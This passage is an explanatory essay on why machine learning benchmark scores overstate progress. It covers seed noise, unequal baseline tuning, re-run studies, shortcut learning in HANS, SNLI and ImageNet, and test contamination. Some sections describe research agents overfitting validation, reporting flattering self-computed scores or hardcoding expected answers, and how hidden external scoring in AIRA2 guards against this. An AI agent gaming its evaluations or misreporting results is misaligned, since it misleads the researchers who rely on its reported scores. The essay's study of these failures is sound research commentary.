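Methods on a real leaderboard usually share one test set, so if it happens to contain many easy pictures, every score rises and the order stays the same. Only the pictures that one method gets right and another gets wrong can change the order. If d is the share of such pictures for two equally good methods, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(d/n). With independent mistakes, d would be 18% in this example and the standard error 0.42 points. Real models' mistakes overlap more than that. The ImageNet models that Mania and colleagues compared differed in this way on only about 40% as many pictures as they would have with independent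 mistakes. If the 20 methods overlapped as much, the winner's false gain would fall from 0.56 to about 0.35 points.

Training adds noise that a shared test set doesn't remove. A network starts from random numbers and sees its training examples in random order, and a number called the random seed fixes both. Suppose that changing the seed typically moves a method's accuracy by 0.4 points. With one run per method, the winner's false gain rises again, to about 0.8 points. A network from a lucky seed may be better even on new pictures, but another group that uses the same method with a different seed will probably not get an equally good network.

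Averaging scores over five seeds reduces the typical seed error from 0.4 to 0.18 points. A team that instead reports the best of its five runs gains nearly half a point over an equally good rival that reports an average. Laboratories can exploit the same effect by testing many private versions and publishing only the best.

Karpathy's research agent tests each change only once. If a change scores well by luck, the agent keeps it even though it may be worthless, and later changes have to beat that score. The agent then discards real improvements that are smaller than the boost from luck.

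### How unequal tuning produces false gains

A larger source of false gains is the baseline, the older method that a new one has to beat. Researchers may spend weeks tuning their own method, trying different learning rates, network sizes and other settings, and then copy the baseline's score from an old paper. Suppose two methods are equally good and their accuracy varies by about one point from one setting to another. The best of 50 settings will be about 2.2 points above the average setting and the best of five about 1.2 points above it, so the method tried with 50 settings will appear a full point better.

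Fresh test items wouldn't expose the mistake of crediting a new idea with a gain that came from better tuning, because the better-tuned model really is more accurate. Recht and colleagues therefore confirmed with new ImageNet pictures that models had improved, but their results didn't show which published ideas were responsible. To find that out, someone has to rerun the old and new methods under equal conditions.

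*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave et al., 2020) retested methods for metric learning, which trains a network to place pictures of the same thing close together so that a program can find similar ones. Papers in this area mostly proposed new loss functions, the formulas that training tries to minimise, and often claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of methods a decade old. The researchers gave every loss function the same network and optimiser, tuned each function's settings on validation data with 50 rounds of automatic search, and averaged the results of ten training runs.

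Most of the published progress disappeared when Musgrave and colleagues retested the loss functions. On photographs of birds, networks trained with the contrastive loss, from 2006, ranked a correct match first about 68% of the time, as often as those trained with any newer function. On photographs of cars, the best newer function did about four percentage points better. The researchers attribute the published gains to changes in network, image processing and optimiser made alongside the new loss functions, and to misleading metrics and tuning on test data. They add that if a gain doesn't exist, the theory offered to explain it must be wrong too. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) uses the case to illustrate the harm poor evaluation does.

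Minor training settings can matter as much as the differences between loss functions. *Learning Intra-Batch Connections for Deep Metric Learning* (2021) varied the number of classes in each training batch and the number of pictures per class. Accuracy fell by up to 2.8 points on the bird dataset and 3.4 on the car dataset, which the paper describes as stable. The equal conditions in Musgrave's study included small batches of 32 pictures, but some newer loss functions may need larger batches to do well.

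### Three more fields re-run

Melis, Dyer and Blunsom found a similar pattern in language modelling, in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017). They compared the LSTM, a network design from 1997 that reads text one word at a time, with two newer designs, and tuned all three with the same automatic search. The score was perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. On a standard set of newspaper text, with about 24 million parameters each, the results were as follows:

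| Design | Published earlier | After equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 78.4 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| Design found by automatic search | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM came out ahead after equal tuning, though the first column makes it look obsolete. Tuning explains only part of its 20-point gain. Its earlier score dates from 2014, and by 2017 researchers had found better ways to stop such networks from memorising their training text, which Melis and colleagues applied to all three designs. The field had made real progress in training methods but had credited part of it to new architectures.

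*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared seven versions of generative adversarial networks, which learn to make pictures by training one network to produce fakes and another to detect them. The researchers tried 100 combinations of settings for each version on each of four sets of pictures, then re-ran the best with different random seeds. They measured the statistical distance between generated and real pictures, so lower scores are better. On CIFAR-10, a standard form of the original 2014 method scored 58.5 and the best later version 55.2, while changing the seed typically moved these scores by about 2. One later version did far better than the original on portraits (30.0 against 55.0) but far worse on handwritten digits (20.3 against 6.8). No version consistently beat the original, and the researchers concluded that a larger computing budget could account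 for many reported improvements.

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested dozens of published changes to the transformer, the design behind current language models. They put the changes into a single code base, trained each resulting model on the same text and tested it on tasks including SuperGLUE and summarisation. Most of the changes did not meaningfully improve results. Most of those that helped were either small changes or came from researchers who had worked in the same code base. One small change, a gated activation function called SwiGLU, raised the SuperGLUE score from about 72 to 76.

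Narang's study used the same training settings throughout instead of tuning them for each change. This saves a lot of computing, but it favours the original transformer, because the settings were chosen to suit it. A change that needs a different learning rate would look useless. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the gains disappear in someone else's code than that the failed changes have no value. Gains that don't transfer are almost as damaging as changes with no value, because the field builds on published methods.

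### Adoption as a slow filter

These four studies each found that a field's papers reported many more improvements than the field had made, though none found that the field had made no progress. Machine learning could still advance because publication is only one step in the loop. Other groups then try the winning method in their own code, with their own data and settings. If the gain came from a lucky seed or a neglected baseline, it will usually disappear, and they will drop the method.

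Narang and colleagues observed that few of the many proposed transformer changes had been widely adopted. Two that helped in their tests, SwiGLU and a simpler way of normalising a network's internal values, later became standard in large language models such as Meta's Llama. This suggests that adoption follows real gains fairly well, although the study itself may have influenced the designers of later models.

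The filter works only when groups repeat a method. In metric learning, many papers compared their results with scores copied from earlier papers, and the apparent progress continued for about four years before Musgrave's study. Failed attempts to reproduce a gain tend to stay unpublished, so each group may have to discover the failure for itself. Re-run studies can speed up the correction. *Learning Intra-Batch Connections for Deep Metric Learning*, published the year after Musgrave's study, included results with settings chosen by Musgrave's procedure, which uses no feedback from the test set.

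### What agents lose by choosing the wrong result

When an agent runs a hundred experiments overnight, no second group repeats them, so the agent's own rule for choosing results has to filter out the noise. *MLE-bench* (2024), a common test for such agents, gives them past Kaggle contests and awards bronze, silver and gold medals by comparing their submissions with the human entries on the private leaderboards. Its main metric, the medal rate, is the share of attempts that win any medal.

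Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, tested several agents on 22 of these contests. Each agent wrote a program to solve the task and kept producing modified versions for 24 hours. It scored each version by splitting the labelled data into five parts, training on four and testing on the fifth, and repeating this until each part had been used once for testing. The average of the five results was the version's validation score, and at the end the agent submitted the version with the highest score.

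The researchers then calculated what would have happened if the agents had submitted the version with the highest test score. Medal rates would have risen by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on how the agent searched, because the agents had often written a program good enough for a medal and then submitted a different one. Also giving the agents test scores during the search made no further difference for two of the search methods. It helped the greedy agents, which always modify the best version so far, but the final choice still accounted for more than 60% of the gap.

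Longer searches made the problem worse. In 90-hour runs, the most successful agent's medal rate peaked at about 53%, six percentage points above the best 24-hour result, then fell while its validation results kept rising. Toledo and colleagues called this systematic overfitting.

The 9 to 13 points overstate what better validation could recover. Picking the program with the highest test score among many means picking partly for luck on those test items, and the same items then decide the medal. In the example of 20 equal methods, this choice would gain 0.56 points without finding a better method, and no rule that selects without seeing the test scores could match that gain.

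Medal thresholds can turn such small differences into large ones. In one contest to detect cacti in aerial photographs, 150 teams scored a perfect 1.0. According to *MLE-World* (2026), an agent that scored 0.99996 won no medal, although it beat about 88% of the entries. *MLE-World* therefore bases its conclusions on percentile, the share of human entries that a submission beats.

Weak baselines are also a problem with agents. When Toledo and colleagues ran an existing agent, AIDE, in their software environment, its medal rate was 45.9%, up from the published 35.2% with the same language model. Their improvements to the agent's design, measured with another language model, added about eight points. If they had compared their improved agent with the published score, they could have credited the design with a gain that came from the environment.

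### Fixing and hiding the data splits

Much the same team at Meta later reconsidered the diagnosis in *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026). They suspected that inconsistent scoring had misled the agents. Each program had reported its own validation score, often on its own random split of the data, so a lucky split could make a poor program look good.

Programming errors could do the same. In a contest to predict which of two chatbots people would prefer, one agent stored the right answers as words but configured the scoring function for numbers. The function then returned an error of 0.0, a perfect score, for any predictions. A search guided by such a score will treat the program as unbeatable and stop making progress.

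The new system, AIRA2, takes scoring away from the agents:

1. Before the search, the researchers divide the labelled data once, with 80% for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for choosing the final submission.
2. The agents see only the labels of the training part.
3. A separate program scores every candidate on the same search data and returns only the score.
4. When the search ends, the system chooses a winner by its score on the last 10%, which played no part in the search.

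A fixed split works like a shared test set. Its 10% may be unusually easy or hard, but it is equally so for every candidate, so much of that luck cancels out when the system compares them.

The team measured the effect by removing one component at a time, using 30 MLE-bench contests, three runs per contest and eight GPUs. The table gives the average percentile against human entries, with standard errors of about 3.5 to 4 points.

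| Version of AIRA2 | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Agents score their own programs | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| One graphics processor instead of eight | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Each attempt starts from scratch | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Fixed one-step prompts | 54.4 | 68.6 | 73.7 |

Without the scoring protocol, AIRA2 scored 15.0 points lower at 24 hours and 19.7 lower at 72. The paper's text gives 13.0 and 18.4, which doesn't match its table, but the effect is large either way. By 72 hours, reliable scoring improved results more than seven extra processors did. The version without it gained nothing from the last two days of search, while the full system gained about four points.

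Hambardzumyan and colleagues then checked whether the agents had overfitted to the search data. If they had, submissions chosen by search score should have become worse over time, and choosing by score on the untouched 10% should have produced better ones. Test results kept improving under both rules and differed only marginally between them. The researchers concluded that noisy evaluation, not memorised data, had caused most of the decline seen in earlier work. They expect that true overfitting may still appear when agents have more computing power.

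The check is good evidence against gradual overfitting to a fixed search set, at least within 72 hours. It also suggests that separating search from final selection contributed little, and that most of the benefit came from consistent external scoring. But the experiment changed several things together, so it can't separate the effects of lucky splits, programming errors and agents reporting flattering scores. The earlier losses also matter even if they were due to noise, because an agent that keeps the luckiest of hundreds of noisy scores is misled even if it has memorised nothing.

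Even with the protocol, choosing by test score would have added about four percentile points at 24 hours. Some of this remaining gap must come from luck, which is unavoidable when choosing by test score.

AIRA2's lead over rival systems is harder to interpret than its ablation results. With a newer language model it scored 81.5 at 24 hours, compared with 72.7 for the strongest rival, but it used eight processors and most rivals used one. With one processor and the older language model, it scored 56.8, while a rival with the same model and number of processors scored 69.6. AIRA2's designers optimised it for large budgets and held back a fifth of the training data, so this comparison isn't entirely fair to it either.

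Results from a newer system suggest that agents can lose fewer good programs. *Humanize MLE Agents* (2026) describes agents that alternate between language models and reserve time for a final review. Of 450 runs, 330 produced at least one program good enough for a medal. The agents still held such a program in 311 of these runs before the review and in 319 after it, so the review reduced the loss from 4.2% of all runs to 2.4%. Some of the mistakes it corrected were far too large to be noise. In one contest, an agent had replaced a gold-medal program that scored 0.848 with one that scored 0.254. The tasks and models differ from those in Toledo's study, so the smaller loss can't be credited to the review alone.

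### Validation gaps across six agents

If all agents use the same scoring system, researchers can compare how far each agent's validation results differ from its test results. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for six agents on 18 research tasks. Every agent used the same language model, GPT-5.4, and could run 100 experiments per task in each of three rounds. The agents saw only validation scores. At the end, the system tested the version with the best validation score once on hidden data.

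The researchers expressed improvement over the starting program as a fraction of the range from the worst to the best possible score, so an improvement of 0.03 in accuracy means three percentage points. The gap is the absolute difference between the validation and test improvements.

| Agent | Average test improvement | Average validation-test gap |
|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v2 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
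| Autoresearch (Karpathy's agent) | 0.192 | 0.033 |
| AIDE | 0.178 | 0.027 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.151 | 0.045 |
| AI Scientist v1 | 0.132 | 0.036 |
| AIRA | 0.132 | 0.040 |

The gaps are small relative to the improvements for the leading agents, but OpenEvolve's gap is nearly a third of its gain. Karpathy's agent had a gap in the middle of the range. The gaps did not correlate significantly with final improvement. Because they are absolute differences, they don't show whether validation scores were too high or too low, so they can't measure overfitting, but they do indicate roughly how much a result may change on new data.

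The measure of test improvement is itself biased upward. Zou and colleagues count a program's improvement as zero if it does worse on the test than the starting program. An agent that changed nothing of substance would show a small average gain, because chance losses would be counted as zero and so wouldn't offset chance gains.

The top two agents, 0.001 apart, are effectively tied. Zou and colleagues then built a seventh agent, which climbs greedily at first and explores more widely when progress stalls. It scored 0.208, a lead of 0.015. But on a single task, AI Scientist v2 averaged 0.349 with a spread of 0.339 between rounds, enough to move its overall average by about 0.01. The team also designed the new agent after seeing how the other six had done on these 18 tasks, then tested it on the same tasks. They describe the result as preliminary support for switching strategies. A firmer test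 would need tasks not used in the agent's design.

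## How models score well by shortcuts

Fresh test items, repeated training runs and hidden data splits all check whether a score would hold up on more items of the same kind. A model can pass all these checks without having the target ability. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token visible on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions. The token is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the benchmark's data but not in the task the benchmark is meant to represent.

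### Why an honest test misses a shortcut

Geirhos and colleagues show how a model can score well by a shortcut, using the artificial task of telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network learned the task and did very well on new pictures made in the same way. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing, because it had learned to classify by position instead of shape. Either method worked on the training pictures, as did counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller.

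Researchers usually make a test set by dividing one collection of data at random. This makes the score an unbiased estimate of the expected error R(f), but it also puts the collection's accidental regularities into both the training set and the test set. When a model uses one of these regularities as a shortcut, its score may be accurate, but R(f) averages over the wrong source of data. Enlarging the test set or keeping it secret doesn't fix this.

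A short calculation shows how little a shortcut can cost on the benchmark itself. Suppose a rule applies to a share a of the items and gives the right answer on a share q of those. A model that always follows the rule, and makes no other mistakes, has an expected error of

R(f) = a × (1 − q)

If exceptions to the rule are rare, this is close to zero. Researchers build challenge sets so that the rule always applies (a = 1) and always fails (q = 0), so the same model gets every item wrong.

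### Word overlap in MNLI

In MNLI, one of the tasks in GLUE, a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models relied on a crude rule of answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The rule gives the right answer for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". But it also answers "entailment" if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge", which is wrong.

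In MNLI's training data, 2,158 examples support the rule and 261 contradict it, so it is right about 89% of the time. Two narrower versions are right about 95% of the time. One applies when the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise, and the other when it is a complete phrase or clause from the premise. The 261 exceptions may do little to stop a model from learning the rule. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle these by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the first.

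The training set has 392,702 pairs, so the exceptions make up 0.07% of it. If the test data have the same mix, a model that always follows the rule loses about seven items in 10,000, or 0.07 percentage points. For a model with 84% accuracy, the standard error on 10,000 items is 0.37 points, more than five times that loss. So MNLI's leaderboard had practically no chance of distinguishing a model that understood who paid whom from one that matched words.

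McCoy's team therefore built a challenge set, HANS, from 30 sentence templates with 1,000 examples each. The rules give the right answer on half of the templates and the wrong answer on the rest. The team chose vocabulary that made every sentence plausible, so a model couldn't reject a hypothesis just because it was absurd. They then trained four models on MNLI and tested them on HANS. Each of the last three columns of the table shows average accuracy on the five types of sentence for which one of the rules fails.

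| Model | MNLI accuracy | Word overlap fails | Unbroken run fails | Complete phrase fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA (ignores word order) | 72.4% | 1% | 3% | 3% |
| ESIM (reads words in order) | 77.3% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN (uses a grammatical parse) | 67.0% | 2% | 6% | 10% |
| BERT (pretrained on other text) | 84.1% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

All four models answered "entailment" to almost everything, so they were nearly always right on examples where the rules work. On examples where the rules fail, most of their scores were below 10%, while random guessing between "entailment" and "no entailment" would have scored 50%.

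BERT did somewhat better than the others but scored 0% on sentence pairs that differed only by swapping the subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Other research had found that BERT could match verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. So it probably had the grammatical information it needed, but training on MNLI had done little to make it use that information.

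### Classifiers that read half of the question

Researchers can also look for shortcuts by withholding information that a system should need. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without a premise there is nothing to infer from, so the classifier should have done no better than always picking the most common answer. On SNLI, an older dataset of the same kind based on photo captions, it scored 67.0%, compared with 34.3% for the most common answer. On MNLI's two test sets it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35%.

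The answers leaked because of how people wrote the sentences. Crowdworkers received a premise and had to invent one hypothesis of each kind, and they fell into habits:

- For a contradiction, they often added a negation such as "nobody" or "never". The word "cat" was also a giveaway, because so many of the captions described dogs.
- For a neutral sentence, they added a reason or purpose that the premise didn't mention, which also made these sentences longer.
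- For an entailment, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal".

The instructions to workers may have encouraged this. Their example of an entailment, for a caption about dogs running through a field, was "There are animals outdoors", and both "animal" and "outdoors" are among the strongest signs of entailment in SNLI. The same kind of workers wrote the training and test items under the same instructions, so the habits appear in both.

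The 67% overstates how many SNLI items the classifier answered from cues, because it would get a third of the remaining items right by guessing. If the classifier either recognised a cue or guessed, it answered about half of SNLI and somewhat under 30% of MNLI from cues.

Gururangan's team then divided each test set into easy items, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard items, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MNLI's first test set, it scored 87.6% and 64.1%. The paper concludes that such models rely heavily on the cues. The gap supports this, but a model that used the hypotheses in the same way as the classifier would have scored close to zero on the hard items, so the full models must have taken a good deal from the premises too.

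Gururangan and colleagues list similar findings for other tasks. For example, models trained only on story endings reached record scores on a test of choosing the right ending for a short story.

### Texture in ImageNet models

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested the widely accepted explanation that image classifiers combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. The researchers made 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with elephant skin. They started from originals that all four of their test networks had classified correctly. People and networks then assigned each picture to one of 16 categories.

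When people chose either the shape or the texture category, they chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The share was much lower for the networks: AlexNet 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. AlexNet, the oldest of the four and the least accurate on ImageNet, relied on shape the most. Four networks that differ in many ways can't establish a trend, but these results don't suggest that raising ImageNet accuracy between 2012 and 2015 moved models closer to how people recognise objects.

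A model can score well on ImageNet without relating distant parts of a picture to each other. The paper reports results for a modified ResNet-50 that can only combine evidence from small patches. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, the model's five best guesses included the right category for 70.0% of pictures. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, this rose to 86.4%. That is an error rate of 13.6%, lower than the 16.4% that won AlexNet the 2012 contest.

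To find out whether the preference for texture came from the network's design or the data, the researchers repainted every ImageNet training picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This kept the shapes but made texture useless for predicting the category. A standard ResNet-50 chose the shape 81% of the time when trained on the repainted pictures, compared with 22% when trained on the originals. The design could therefore use shape, but the original pictures had made texture easier to use.

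The test measures a preference, so choosing the texture isn't strictly a mistake. A cat-shaped piece of elephant skin has no correct label, and the researchers told their human participants so. Many of the pictures were hard for everyone, and the percentages exclude answers that matched neither shape nor texture.

### ObjectNet and unusual photographs

ImageNet photographs also tend to show objects in typical positions and settings. People usually post pictures of chairs, for example, that stand upright in a room, seen from the front. To remove this regularity, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) had nearly 6,000 crowdworkers photograph household objects at home for *ObjectNet*. A phone app told the workers which room to use, how to turn the object and what angle to photograph it from, all chosen at random. The team kept 50,000 of about 96,000 pictures, in 313 categories, and released them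 only as a test set, with a rule against training on them.

ObjectNet shares 113 of these categories with ImageNet. Six leading ImageNet networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet in the shared categories. Scores had dropped only 11 to 14 points on Recht and colleagues' rebuilt ImageNet test, which kept the original's style of photography.

The newer networks did better than the older ones on both ImageNet and ObjectNet, so years of competition on ImageNet had also improved the recognition of oddly placed objects. The gap between scores on the two tests remained large.

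### Whether challenge sets exaggerate failure

One objection is that these tests use strange material. HANS contains sentences such as "The lawyer by the actor ran", which few people would write. Crowdworkers got only 76% of a sample right, compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier study, even after McCoy and colleagues excluded more than half of the participants for failing simple control questions. Three linguists scored 97%.

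The difficulty of the sentences doesn't explain the models' results, though. Crowdworkers were right about equally often when the correct answer was "entailment" (75%) and when it was not (77%). The models were close to 100% on the first kind and close to zero on the second, so HANS is good evidence about which rule they followed.

The low HANS scores and the high MNLI scores are both accurate for the different mixtures of sentences they cover, but a low HANS score is poor evidence of how often a model would be wrong in use. That depends on a and q in the user's own data. In text like MNLI's, exceptions make up 0.07% of pairs, but someone who used such a model to check who owes money to whom in a set of contracts would encounter them much more often.

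The objection is stronger for ObjectNet. Borji (2020) pointed out in *ObjectNet Dataset* that many of the photographs show several objects, while the networks had trained on pictures that mostly show one. He drew a box around the intended object in each of 18,574 photographs and gave the networks only that part. Their accuracy was about 20 to 30 points higher than in his own tests on the full pictures, and for bananas it rose from 27% to 70%. He also found wrong labels, objects that a person could identify only by reading the packaging, and some that people could hardly recognise.

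Borji calculated that even if cropping added 30 points to the best published results, a gap of at least 15 points would remain. The objection could therefore account for as much as two-thirds of the reported drop. But cropping also removes most of the background, so some of the gain may reflect the effect that ObjectNet was designed to expose. *ObjectNet* reported human accuracy of around 95% in a pilot study, but participants only had to name the objects in a scene. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) still recommends ObjectNet for testing models in realistic situations and calls for a proper measurement of human performance on it.

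*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) describes a different problem with test sets that people write by trying sentences on a model and keeping the ones it gets wrong. That model will score zero on the set however rare its mistakes are, and similar models will also do badly. Bowman concludes that absolute scores on these sets don't measure ability.

HANS largely escapes this criticism because its designers started from a theory about a rule, generated sentences from templates and included cases where the rule works. The criticism applies more to Gururangan's hard items, which were included because a classifier failed on them. It also applies more to the general advice in Geirhos and colleagues' 2020 paper to use tests that most current models struggle with. Choosing tests this way is sensible for finding faults in limited time, but a reader who sees only those tests will underestimate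 what the models can do.

### What extra training examples repaired

If a shortcut comes from the training data, changing the data should remove it. McCoy's team tested this by adding 30,000 examples made from the HANS templates to MNLI's training set, an increase of about 8%. None of these examples appeared in HANS itself. The models then did very well on HANS, except that DA still failed where word order mattered.

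The models might only have memorised the templates, so the researchers repeated the training with six of the 30 sentence types left out at a time, and tested the models on the missing types. The results were mixed. In one experiment, BERT always recognised that a sentence beginning "Unless the senators ran" doesn't imply that the senators ran. But it also denied, 97% of the time, that a sentence beginning "Because the banker ran" implies that the banker ran. It had replaced one crude rule with the opposite one for these sentences. On another research group's comparisons, which used a different vocabulary, the extra examples improved accuracy greatly for short sentences and modestly for long ones.

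These repairs changed the models' behaviour far more than their benchmark scores. With the extra examples, MNLI accuracy rose from 84.1% to 84.4% for BERT and from 77.3% to 77.6% for ESIM, but fell from 67.0% to 63.9% for SPINN and from 72.4% to 66.0% for DA. Training ResNet-50 only on repainted pictures cut its ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training it on both kinds of picture, then on the originals alone, gave 76.7%.

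Changes to a model's design can have the same uneven effect. In *SesameBERT*, Su and Cheng (2019) changed how BERT combines information from its layers and reported that their version did better on HANS. On MNLI's two test sets, it scored 83.7% and 83.6%, compared with 84.6% and 83.4% for the original.

Someone who kept only the changes that raised the benchmark score would have thrown out several of these repairs and treated the rest as minor. Benchmark climbing therefore gives researchers almost no reason to remove a shortcut, and sometimes rewards them for keeping it. The same applies to a research agent that selects changes by validation score. The hidden labels in AIRA2 stop an agent from misreporting its results, but the hidden items still come from the same collection as the training items. In each case above, a person suspected a particular shortcut and then built a test for it outside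 the loop.

### Larger pretrained models and the warning against underclaiming

Later models avoided some of these failures without being trained on examples that targeted them. In 2017 Jia and Liang tested systems on SQuAD, a benchmark of questions whose answers appear in a passage of text. They automatically added a misleading sentence to each passage, which fooled many leading systems but not people. Bowman compares the best system they studied with two later ones pretrained on large amounts of text. The scores give partial credit for answers that overlap with the right one, and the last two columns show scores on two versions of the altered test.

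| System | Year | Original SQuAD | Harder version | Easier version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet (several models combined) | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

Over two years, the shortfall from a perfect score fell by about half on the harder version, from 61 points to 31, and by a slightly smaller proportion on the original test, from 19 to 11. So the newer systems improved at least as much at resisting the misleading sentences as at the ordinary task, though these sentences still lowered XLNet's score by 20 points.

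Bowman complained that other researchers went on citing the 2017 result as a fact about current systems. He built SNLI and was one of Gururangan's co-authors, so he didn't object to looking for such failures, only to the delay in studying newer models. Among ten papers that analysed pretrained models at a 2021 conference, none covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT. A newcomer to the literature would compare the successes of the latest models with the failures of models two generations older.

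On SuperGLUE's pronoun task, BERT scored slightly worse than chance in a test with few training examples, while the later DeBERTa reached about 96%. Some of that difference may not reflect a gain in ability. The task comes from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense. Geirhos and colleagues note in their 2020 paper that researchers who examined the challenge after models began to do suspiciously well found more shortcuts than its designers had foreseen.

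Bowman thinks that understating what systems can do causes practical harm. A company that can see its system working will stop listening to researchers who insist that it doesn't understand language, and may then ignore their accurate warnings about bias. Society will also be less prepared for systems that work well. His warning applies to the HANS results too. They describe four models that McCoy's team trained on MNLI in 2019, so they can't be assumed to hold for the language models of 2026.

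### Broader training pictures

In vision, researchers hoped that larger and more varied image collections would make such regularities less useful. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) contains some evidence that the strongest models came to depend less on the background. Replacing the background with plain grey made most models less accurate but the best ones more accurate. Rotating the background while keeping the object upright cost weaker models some accuracy but did not affect the best ones.

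Unusual orientations remained a problem. *Objaverse* (2022) tested versions of CLIP, a model that learns from pictures and their captions and can classify objects without training on the benchmark. The researchers rendered 12 images of each object from random angles on a plain background. The models recognised an object in a single image far less often than they recognised it in at least one of the 12, and the researchers concluded that the models were strongly overfitted to standard views.

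The comparison exaggerates the effect, because a model is more likely to get at least one of 12 attempts right than to get a single attempt right, even if the angle has nothing to do with its mistakes. The experiment fits the idea that CLIP depends on familiar views, but the size of the gap doesn't measure how much it depends on them.

### Shortcuts in data that language models write

The models in the HANS study were trained on MNLI's examples, so they also learned the workers' habits. A general-purpose language model can answer such questions without that training, which makes it less likely to learn shortcuts this way. HANS is also less useful as a test now, because its sentences and answers have been public since 2019 and a model that scores well today may have been trained on them.

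Classifiers trained on the old datasets still learn the old cues. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) again trained a model on SNLI's hypotheses alone. For contradictions, the model's strongest cues were "not", "nobody", "no" and "never", and its average confidence was 84%. The paper's remedy gives less weight during training to examples that such a model classifies easily. Accuracy on SNLI was only 0.20 percentage points lower without the remedy, so here too the benchmark score hardly shows whether a model has been protected against the shortcut.

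Replacing the crowdworkers with language models doesn't remove the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) tested SNLI-style sentence pairs written by three language models. Classifiers trained on the hypotheses alone reached high accuracy, as they had on the sentences people wrote. Those trained on one language model's sentences also did much better on another's than on SNLI, which suggests that the language models share writing habits.

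The second study identifies a risk for benchmarks built with a language model's help. If one model writes the test items and another writes the training data, the two sets may share the same accidental cues even though they come from separate sources. Neither study measures whether a current language model uses shortcuts in its own answers.

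## Raising the score without a better method

Models learn shortcuts from their training data, often without their developers noticing, whereas evaluation gaming comes from whoever runs the improvement loop. A company can raise its score without improving its method by testing 27 versions of a model on a public leaderboard and publishing only the best result. A research agent can raise its score by writing the expected answers into its program.

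People can also inflate a score by accident. A laboratory that collects training text from the web may pick up a benchmark's questions, which has the same effect on the score as adding them on purpose.

### Contamination and the GSM1k test

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. On MNIST it was easy to avoid, because the training and test images came in separate files. Language models train on text from across the internet, where many benchmarks' questions and answers are posted. Hardt points out in his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that the people who evaluate such a model neither know nor control what it was trained on.

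One check is to test models on new questions. GSM8K is a popular set of grade school arithmetic word problems. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI commissioned about a thousand new problems, called GSM1k, to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Several families of language models did clearly worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets.

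This pattern is clearer evidence of contamination than the drop on the rebuilt ImageNet test, where every model lost a similar amount. If the new arithmetic problems were simply harder, the leading models' scores should have fallen too, although models near the maximum score have fewer points to lose. Zhang and colleagues also found that models assigning a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to show larger drops, as expected if they had memorised some of the problems. The relationship was only moderate, so memorisation probably wasn't the only cause.

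New questions are no longer new once they enter the training data, so the researchers did not publish GSM1k with the paper. Keeping the questions secret gives only limited protection, because testing a commercial model usually means sending them to the company that runs it.

### Practice on the test task

A developer can also prepare a model for a test without using its questions. If a benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions about law and medicine, the developer can train the model on thousands of other questions in the same format. This training breaks no rule and may teach the model something useful, but it distorts comparisons when one model has had more of it than another. Hardt compares this to an exam in which a weaker student has crammed harder than a stronger one.

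His remedy is to fine-tune every model, which means training it a little further, on the same task-specific data before comparing them. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt tried this in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024). On GSM8K and on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, newer models had outscored older ones trained with a similar amount of computing power. After this fine-tuning, that advantage largely disappeared.

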